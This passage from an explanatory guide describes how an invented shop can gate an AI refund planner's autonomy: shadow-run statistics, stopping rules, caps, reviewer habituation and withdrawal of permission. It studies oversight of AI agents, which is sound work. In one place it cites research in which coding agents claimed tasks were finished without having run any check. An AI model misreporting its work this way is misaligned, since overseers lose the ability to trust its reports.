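Here *m* is the number of proposals per customer and *ρ* is the correlation between them. It is 0 if errors on the same customer are unrelated, and 1 if the planner gets all of a customer's proposals right or all of them wrong. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 220 refunds carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. Even 100 cases with no errors would give a bound of 3.0%, and the shop found an error, so refunds no longer clearly pass.

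Kaur cautions that the design effect is an approximation, and that the reduced number shouldn't go into the exact formula as if it were a real sample size. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary between customers. With the same assumptions, it gives a bound of about 3.2%, so the conclusion holds.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. The shop can't estimate it from these refunds, because one error provides almost no evidence about whether errors occur together. The simplest solution is to review one refund from each of 220 different customers, so that no correction for repeated customers is needed. Correlation can also make a result look worse than it is. If all five bad address changes came from one confusing case, the planner may have only one fault to fix.

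Repeating the same case is an extreme form of this. Pandey and Küpper gave one model their eleven invented cases five times each, and its five answers to each case were identical. The correlation was 1, so the 55 calls give no more information about its accuracy on new cases than 11 calls would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard error that counts a group of perfectly correlated answers as one observation, unrelated answers in full, and partly correlated answers somewhere in between. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups for this method, slightly more than the shop's 44 customers. With fewer groups, the margins of error tend to be too small.

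A report should therefore state what it counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure doesn't show how many responses were harmful. The shop could similarly confuse the share of faulty proposals with the share of customers who would receive one.

### A fixed plan

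The shop should decide before the run how many refunds to review and how many errors to allow. Each row of the table is one such plan. Under every plan, a planner with a true error rate of 2.4% has at most a 5% chance of being approved. The last column shows the chance of approval for a good planner, with a true error rate of 0.5%.

| Errors allowed | Refunds to review | Chance that a good planner passes |
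|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124 | 54% |
| 1 | 196 | 74% |
| 2 | 261 | 86% |
| 3 | 321 | 92% |

The shortest plan would reject a good planner almost half the time. A plan that allows up to two errors is much less likely to do so and costs $137 more at $1 per review.

The number of reviews needed rises steeply as the true error rate gets closer to the limit. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates how many cases are needed for a given 95% bound when the true rate is 5%. An expected bound of 7.5% takes 312 cases, 6% takes 1,564 and 5.5% takes 5,711. If the true error rate for the shop's refunds were 2%, the shop would need roughly 3,500 reviews before it could expect a bound below the break-even rate, so it would do better to improve the planner.

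### Looking early and often

Each plan in the table works only if the shop chooses it in advance. A manager may instead check the figures every day and end the run as soon as the bound falls below 2.4%. With no errors, that happens after 124 refunds. With one, two or three errors, it happens after 196, 261 or 321 refunds respectively. A planner with a true error rate of exactly 2.4% would pass at one of these four points about 11% of the time, more than twice the intended risk. The risk grows as long as the manager keeps checking. Extending a disappointing run in the hope of better numbers also raises this risk.

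Employees can still watch the run for equipment faults. But if they want to be able to approve the planner at any time, they need a method that remains valid when they check the results repeatedly. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which evaluates agents that play games with hidden information, uses a *confidence sequence*. This is a series of intervals, one after each case, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals are valid only for a single check at a time fixed in advance.

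*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes another method, based on *e-values*. An e-value can be understood as the balance of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a claim. Here, the claim is that at least 2.4% of the planner's refunds are unacceptable. If the shop expects the true rate to be about 0.5%, it multiplies the balance by 0.995/0.976 (about 1.02) after each acceptable refund and by 0.005/0.024 (about 0.21) after each unacceptable one. If the claim is true, the balance doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The shop can therefore check the balance after every refund and approve the planner once it reaches $20.

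With 219 acceptable refunds and one unacceptable one, the balance is about $14, so the shop would have to continue. Without another error, the balance would reach $20 after 238 refunds, compared with 196 under the fixed plan that allows one error. The test needs 42 more reviews because it lets the shop stop at any time. It still requires independent cases, so the shop should count one refund per customer here too.

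### Changing the prompt midway

Suppose the shop improves the planner's prompt after two weeks because of the one bad refund. The run now contains about 110 reviewed refunds from each of two planners. Even if the new planner makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 2.7%, so it doesn't pass. The shop can't add the first 110 refunds to its sample because the old planner made those decisions. Running the new prompt on the old cases can reveal new faults, but the shop still needs a fresh sample, as it does after changing the judge or the validator.

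OpenAI's forecasting study shows how much a well-meant change to an analysis can affect the result. Williams and colleagues tested whether their simulation forecast rates of forbidden content better than the challenging prompts did. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable if there were no real difference, was 0.13 for the forecasts registered in March, which is weak evidence. It fell to 0.006 with the improved simulation in April, then rose to 0.047 after the team found and corrected an error in the forecasts based on challenging prompts. The team doesn't count this final result as confirmation, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05, because it had already seen the outcomes by then. It published the results of all three versions, which lets readers judge the changes.

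The shop can use an early period for improvements, as Wu did with the silent observer. It can then freeze the model, prompt, tools, policy and validator, and start counting proposals from zero. If an urgent fault later forces a change, the count restarts.

### Reviewing more of the dangerous cases

A random sample contains few of the cases that worry the shop most. If the 300 reviewed proposals are typical, about 85 of the 1,700 that passed are account closures. Reviewing all 85 instead of only the 15 in the sample costs another $70. If reviewers find no errors, the bound for closures falls from 18% to 3.5%. Dividing the proposals into groups and choosing a separate sample size for each is called *stratified sampling*.

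The shop must then reweight the results to get an overall error rate. Suppose that in another review it marks 100 of the 1,700 passed proposals as risky, for example because of a large amount or a new account. Reviewers read all 100 and a random 200 of the other 1,600. They would forbid four of the risky proposals and two of the ordinary ones. The unweighted rate is 6 in 300, or 2%, but each ordinary proposal in the sample represents eight. The estimated total is therefore 4 + 2 × 8 = 20 bad proposals in 1,700, or 1.2%. The shop needs the weighted rate to predict overall performance and the separate rates to decide what to allow. One more error found among the ordinary proposals would add eight to the estimated total, so reviewers can't neglect that group.

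Reweighting works only if every proposal had some chance of being selected for review. A team that reviews only suspicious cases learns nothing about errors that don't look suspicious.

Rare failures can also come from chance in the model's own output. A planner may respond sensibly to the same message 9,999 times and badly once, and a shadow run usually samples only one response. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates the probability of such failures by sampling outputs from a distribution in which they are more common, then weighting each output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under that distribution. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished outputs that seem likely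 to end in failure. It chooses these outputs using the model's internal signals, which a shop that rents its model from a provider usually can't see. Both methods require someone to define the failure first.

### Harms too rare for shadow traffic

At 85 closures every four weeks, the shop would have about 1,100 a year. An error rate of 0.1% would mean roughly one wrongly closed account a year. To show that the rate is no higher, reviewers would need about 3,000 clean closures, which would take nearly three years to collect. The shop would probably have replaced the model by then, and the count would have to start again. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 cases, Kaur calculates that 299,572 clean cases are needed, which would take more than eleven years to collect at 2,000 proposals every four weeks.

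A smaller sample with no errors should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often such harms occur. Suppose someone considers error rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely, then sees 520 cases without an error. By Kaur's figures, they should still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. If there had been one error in the 520 cases, that probability would be 61%, so at these rates a single failure changes the estimate more than a clean record does.

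The bound also applies only to cases like those in the sample. If fraudsters show up only after the planner is allowed to make payments, a shadow-mode sample of any size can't bound how often the planner will pay them.

Deliberate attacks can provide evidence much faster if they distinguish a safe planner from an unsafe one. Kaur gives an example, with invented rates, of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful attack is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would be for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. An attack that succeeds equally often against both provides no evidence. The shop can test its attacks on a planner it has deliberately weakened and on one it has good reason to trust. If one tester sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the last reply, the shop should count them as one trial, and an independent repetition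 has to start from the beginning.

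## Granting limited execution and taking it back

At the end of the four weeks, the invented shop has to decide what its planner may do next in each action class. A class can stay in shadow mode, move to execution with approval for each action, or move to limited execution within caps.

A cap on the amount limits the damage from one error, and a cap on the rate limits how often the planner can repeat it before somebody notices. A cap on scope keeps the planner away from cases the shadow run hardly covered, such as orders from new accounts. Reversibility is more like a yes-or-no condition. If the shop can neither undo an action nor write off its cost, an employee should confirm it, however good the planner's record is.

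Suppose the shop allows approval when the upper 95% bound on a class's error rate is below 5%, and execution when the bound is below 2.4%, the break-even rate for refunds. Like all the shop's figures, these thresholds are invented.

| Action class | Errors found | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1 in 220, from 44 customers | 3.2% | Approval of each refund |
| Address changes | 5 in 65 | 15.5% | Shadow, until the developers have fixed the cause |
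| Account closures | 0 in 15 | 18.1% | Shadow, until reviewers have read all 85 closures |

If all 85 closures prove acceptable, their bound falls to 3.5% and they can move to approval. They should stay there, because the shop can't undo a wrong closure.

The planner can't yet issue refunds on its own only because the 220 refunds came from 44 customers. If each had come from a different customer, the bound would have been 2.1%, and the planner could have started paying refunds. For now, an employee has to confirm each one while the shop collects better evidence.

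Under a new plan, fixed in advance, reviewers will read one refund from each of 261 customers, and the planner passes if they would forbid no more than two. The reviewers shouldn't be the employees who approve the refunds, and they shouldn't know which ones were approved. If the first run was typical, about 1,250 refunds will pass the validator in four weeks. At five per customer, they will come from about 250 customers, so collecting the new sample will take slightly more than four weeks.

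### A one-page gate for refunds

The shop should write the gate before it sees the results, and keep it short enough for the support staff to read.

| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Action class | Refunds to the card that paid for the order |
| Planner | The versions of the model, prompt, tools, policy expectations and validator that ran in shadow |
| Owner | The head of customer support, who can stop execution without asking anyone |
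| Approval of each refund | Upper 95% bound on the error rate below 5% |
| Limited execution | At most two unacceptable refunds among 261 from different customers, and the validator rejects every planted fault |
| Caps | €50 per refund, one refund per customer in 30 days, 20 refunds and €600 a day, no accounts younger than 90 days |
| Checks | Reviewers read every executed refund for the first five days, then one in five at random |
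| Expiry | 30 November, unless the owner renews the permission on new evidence |
| Automatic stop | A refund breaks a hard rule or goes out twice, the validator or the log fails, or any version changes |
| Withdrawal by the owner | Reviewers forbid three refunds in a block of 100, or there are signs of organised fraud |

The 261 refunds should all fall within the caps, because the planner's error rate may differ between small and large refunds.

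A limit of 2.4% leaves no margin for the planner to do worse in live use than in shadow, but the caps provide some. Suppose the €50 cap lowers the average loss from an unacceptable refund from $120 to $70. The break-even rate then rises to about 3.8%, even after the shop pays for the model and for checking one refund in five. The shop would not lose money even if the live error rate were 3.6%, one and a half times the limit. The daily cap also limits rare large losses. A fraudster who finds a weakness on Saturday morning can take at most €1,200 by Sunday night, compared with about $10,000 in the earlier example without caps.

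The owner should be someone who has to deal with the bad refunds and didn't build the planner. The permission expires at the end of November because December brings gifts, late parcels and customers who rarely shop there. The expiry date also ends execution if everybody forgets about the gate.

### What published schemes demand

Four papers also propose dividing autonomy into levels. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes stages for agents that analyse satellite images after disasters, and *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) does the same for programming agents. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) sets out readiness levels for agents in large companies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. None of the four reports a deployment in which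 its levels decided what an agent could do.

| Scheme | Evidence required before the agent acts without approval | Thresholds | Basis so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelidis and colleagues | Repeated tests, replays of past disasters, a shadow run on live ones, and a period of supervised use | Left to the emergency service | A review of twelve studies of such agents |
| Khan and Kumar K S | Independent proof for each claim of finished work, or a warning that it is missing | Some proposed | 45 work sessions of one developer |
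| Sure | Software that enforces the rules, and records that allow each decision to be replayed | At least 3 out of 4 for controls where the risk is high | Invented cases |
| Feng and colleagues | None fixed, because the level is the developer's choice | None | Conceptual argument |

The satellite scheme is closest to the shop's procedure. Archives of past disasters hold the original requests, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered, so an emergency service can replay those disasters without risk. In the shadow stage, the agent works on live disasters but releases nothing. The service measures how often the agent's output matches the analysts', how often it correctly declines to answer and how much time it would save. Good results have to hold across types of disaster, much as the shop judges each action class separately.

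Angelidis and colleagues also want each test repeated, which the shop hasn't done. If an agent gets a case right in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimated chance that *k* attempts would all be right is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts, drawn from the *n*, that contain only successes. With four successes in five attempts, the success rate is 80%, but only 6 of the 10 possible pairs are both right, so the estimated chance for two attempts is 60%. The shop could repeat a few dozen refund cases to find those where the planner's answer changes between attempts. Only one of the twelve studies repeated its runs, and Angelidis and colleagues found no published replay or shadow study of such an agent. They conclude that the evidence supports assistance only.

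A gate also needs a definition of what counts as evidence. Khan and Kumar K S estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent changed code ended without any check after the last change. In 57.8% of the cases where the agent marked a task as finished after changing code, it had run no check in between. For the level at which several agents build on each other's work, they propose that at least 95% of claims that a task is finished should have proof, compared with 42.2% in their data. But their prototype detects only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so an agent whose tests all failed could meet the target. They rank this fault first on their list of improvements. The prototype only observes, and they have not yet built the part that would grant or refuse permissions.

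Sure focuses on controls. In one hypothetical case, a finance agent is allowed to prepare a $75,000 payment, but company policy requires extra approval above $50,000, so the payment instruction must not go out until that approval is given. This is a sensible way to test whether a cap works, but it is a poor test of the agent's judgment because software can enforce every limit while the agent proposes the wrong payment within them. The company also needs to measure the error rate of the agent's proposed payments.

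Feng and colleagues separate an agent's autonomy from its ability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. This distinction supports leaving account closures at the approval stage permanently, even if the planner never makes a mistake. Feng and colleagues also suggest an outside body could certify an agent's level of autonomy.

Participants in an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 reached a similar position, which they call validated deployment. They say the conditions for releasing an agent should depend on its autonomy, abilities and the sensitivity of its work, and should cover updating and withdrawing it. The organisation that uses the agent decides how much autonomy to grant and when to extend or restrict it, and independent evaluators check that the agent meets the conditions. The participants regard this as a continuing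 duty that a single approval can't fulfil. They give principles but no numbers, and acknowledge that established methods for testing and releasing agents are still scarce.

### Approval by habit

Employee approval can serve as a middle stage between shadow mode and independent execution. An employee can stop a wrong refund before the money leaves, but only if they read what they approve. Approval also lets the shop see how customers and the payment system respond to the planner's actions, which shadow mode can't show.

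Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since even a perfect reviewer at the shop would approve about 98% of the proposals that pass its validator.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

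The overlap is more worrying for the shop because its employees would see only refunds that the validator has already passed. The testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results while making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a support employee who knows the customers may pay more attention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic's data. People apparently scrutinise occasional, substantial decisions but stop reading when small requests keep coming.

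The effect was milder among programmers who review code submitted by agents to public projects. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient toward all code. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. An improvement would justify more approvals and perhaps fewer comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which draws on the same collection of reviews, puts the change at a quarter of a standard deviation, usually considered small. Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer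 than half of the submissions.

Users may also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible for a programmer who can see the work on the screen, but the shop's planner can pay a refund in a second with nobody watching. Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, but these include e-mails to customers, which a support agent sends all day.

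The shop can calculate how attentive its employees need to be. Let *p* be the share of unacceptable refunds and *q* the share of those that employees catch. If each approval takes $1 of an employee's time and employees never refuse a good refund, the average gain per proposed refund is:

(1 − *p*) × $3 − *p* × (1 − *q*) × $120 − $1

At the measured error rate of 0.5%, the approval stage pays for itself even if employees catch nothing. At 3.2%, the worst plausible rate, they have to catch about half of the unacceptable refunds. If the €50 cap also applies during the approval stage and lowers the average loss to $70, they need to catch only 15%. The paid testers managed that only early in their sessions. Caps should therefore also apply during the approval stage, where they may protect the shop more than the approvals do.

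Approval is still worth having as a middle stage if the shop keeps it short and measures how well it works. To measure it, the shop can occasionally plant an unacceptable refund in the queue, with software that stops the payment if an employee approves it. The share of planted refunds that employees catch is an estimate of *q*, which the approval rate can't provide. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. The shop could also ask employees to enter the amount they would refund before they see the planner's figure, which takes longer but requires them to read the case.

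### Changes that void the evidence

The shop's permission covers one planner, one policy and the customers it has seen. After a change, some of the old work remains useful.

| Change | What the shop can still use | What it has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The saved cases and reference choices, to look for gross faults | The shadow run |
| New prompt or tool | The same | The shadow run for every class the change could affect |
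| New policy | The saved proposals, scored against the new policy | The shadow run, if the planner reads the policy |
| New validator | All saved proposals | The review of a fresh sample of those it passes |
| New kind of customer | The results for existing customers | A shadow run for the new group |

A "new model" includes one the provider has updated under the same name, so the shop should request a fixed version where the provider offers one. Correcting even one sentence in the prompt counts as a new prompt. The gate stops execution automatically when any version changes because staff will be tempted to call small changes trivial.

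This strict rule could discourage improvements, since each would take four weeks to test. The shop can avoid most of the delay by letting the old planner keep executing actions while the new one runs in shadow on the same customers. The old planner's permission lasts until it expires, and the new one takes over only after it passes the gate. The shop can also test several small improvements in one run.

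New types of customers are easier to overlook because nothing in the software changes. If the shop starts selling to businesses, refunds will involve invoices and bulk orders that the planner has never handled. The validator should send these cases to employees until there is evidence of how well the planner handles the new group.

### A shadow sample after execution begins

Once the planner pays refunds, employees no longer decide those cases independently, so the shop can't compare the planner's decisions with theirs. To keep part of this comparison, the shop can choose one in ten eligible customers at random before the planner starts on their cases. An employee handles these cases while the planner stays in shadow mode.

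At 20 executed refunds a day, this adds about two shadow cases a day, or about 60 in four weeks. Even if reviewers find no errors in 60 cases, error rates of up to about 5% remain plausible, so the sample can reveal only a sharp decline. The shadow cases also give employees some practice with ordinary refunds and let the shop check whether employees have become stricter or more generous since the first run.

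Because the planner's customers are chosen at random, the shop can also compare what happens to the two groups afterwards. If the planner's customers write again much more often, or dispute more payments with their bank, the planner is probably the cause. An ordinary shadow run can't provide this comparison. After three months there would be about 1,800 customers in one group and 200 in the other, enough to detect a large difference in common events but not a difference in fraud, which is rare.

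### When to withdraw permission

Some faults should stop execution without waiting for statistics. A double payment or a broken hard rule shows that a control has failed, and the shop doesn't yet know how many other refunds the failure affects. The same applies if the validator passes a planted fault. Claude Code has a small automatic withdrawal of this kind. According to Anthropic, the program goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session.

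Even a good planner makes a few errors of judgment, so the gate counts them and withdraws permission when reviewers mark three refunds in a block of 100 as forbidden. A planner with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail this test in about 1.4% of blocks, and one with a rate of 5% in about 88%. The rule works faster when reviewers read more refunds. At an error rate of 5%, they find the third bad refund after 60 reviews on average. This takes three days during the first five days, when they read everything. Later, at four reviews a day, it takes 15 days, during which the planner issues about 15 bad refunds, costing roughly $1,050.

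Other signals can appear before the reviewers find anything:

- The number of refund requests per order rises, or many customers suddenly describe the damage in the same words.
- The planner reaches its daily cap several days in a row.
- The validator's rejections rise sharply, or stop altogether.
- More customers write again after a refund or dispute a payment.

Each of these signals can have an innocent cause. A batch of badly packed kettles, for example, will raise the number of refund requests even if the planner works well. The shop should therefore set a threshold for each signal. When a signal crosses its threshold, refunds need approval again while the owner investigates. If the planner is at fault, or nobody can find the cause within a few days, refunds go back to shadow mode.

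Angelidis and colleagues would withdraw permission "on any drift". Taken literally, this is too strict, because error rates and the mix of cases vary from week to week even when nothing is wrong. If the rule stops the planner that often, employees will soon ignore it. Khan and Kumar K S propose automatic demotion when a measure passes a set threshold, which is easier to apply consistently, though they haven't tested it either.

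To withdraw permission, the shop removes the planner's access to the payment system. It also has to cancel pending refunds, hand open cases to employees with a note of what the planner has already promised, and review every refund since the last check that found no problem. Before the planner can issue refunds again, the shop has to test it on a new sample from different customers, because the old sample predates the fault.

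The staff must also have time to take over the work. Each refund the planner handles saves them about six minutes, so taking back 20 a day adds two hours of work a day. If the shop has already cut those hours, the owner will hesitate to withdraw permission even when the gate requires it. The shop should keep the hours available at least until the first renewal, and hand refunds back to the staff for a day as a rehearsal.
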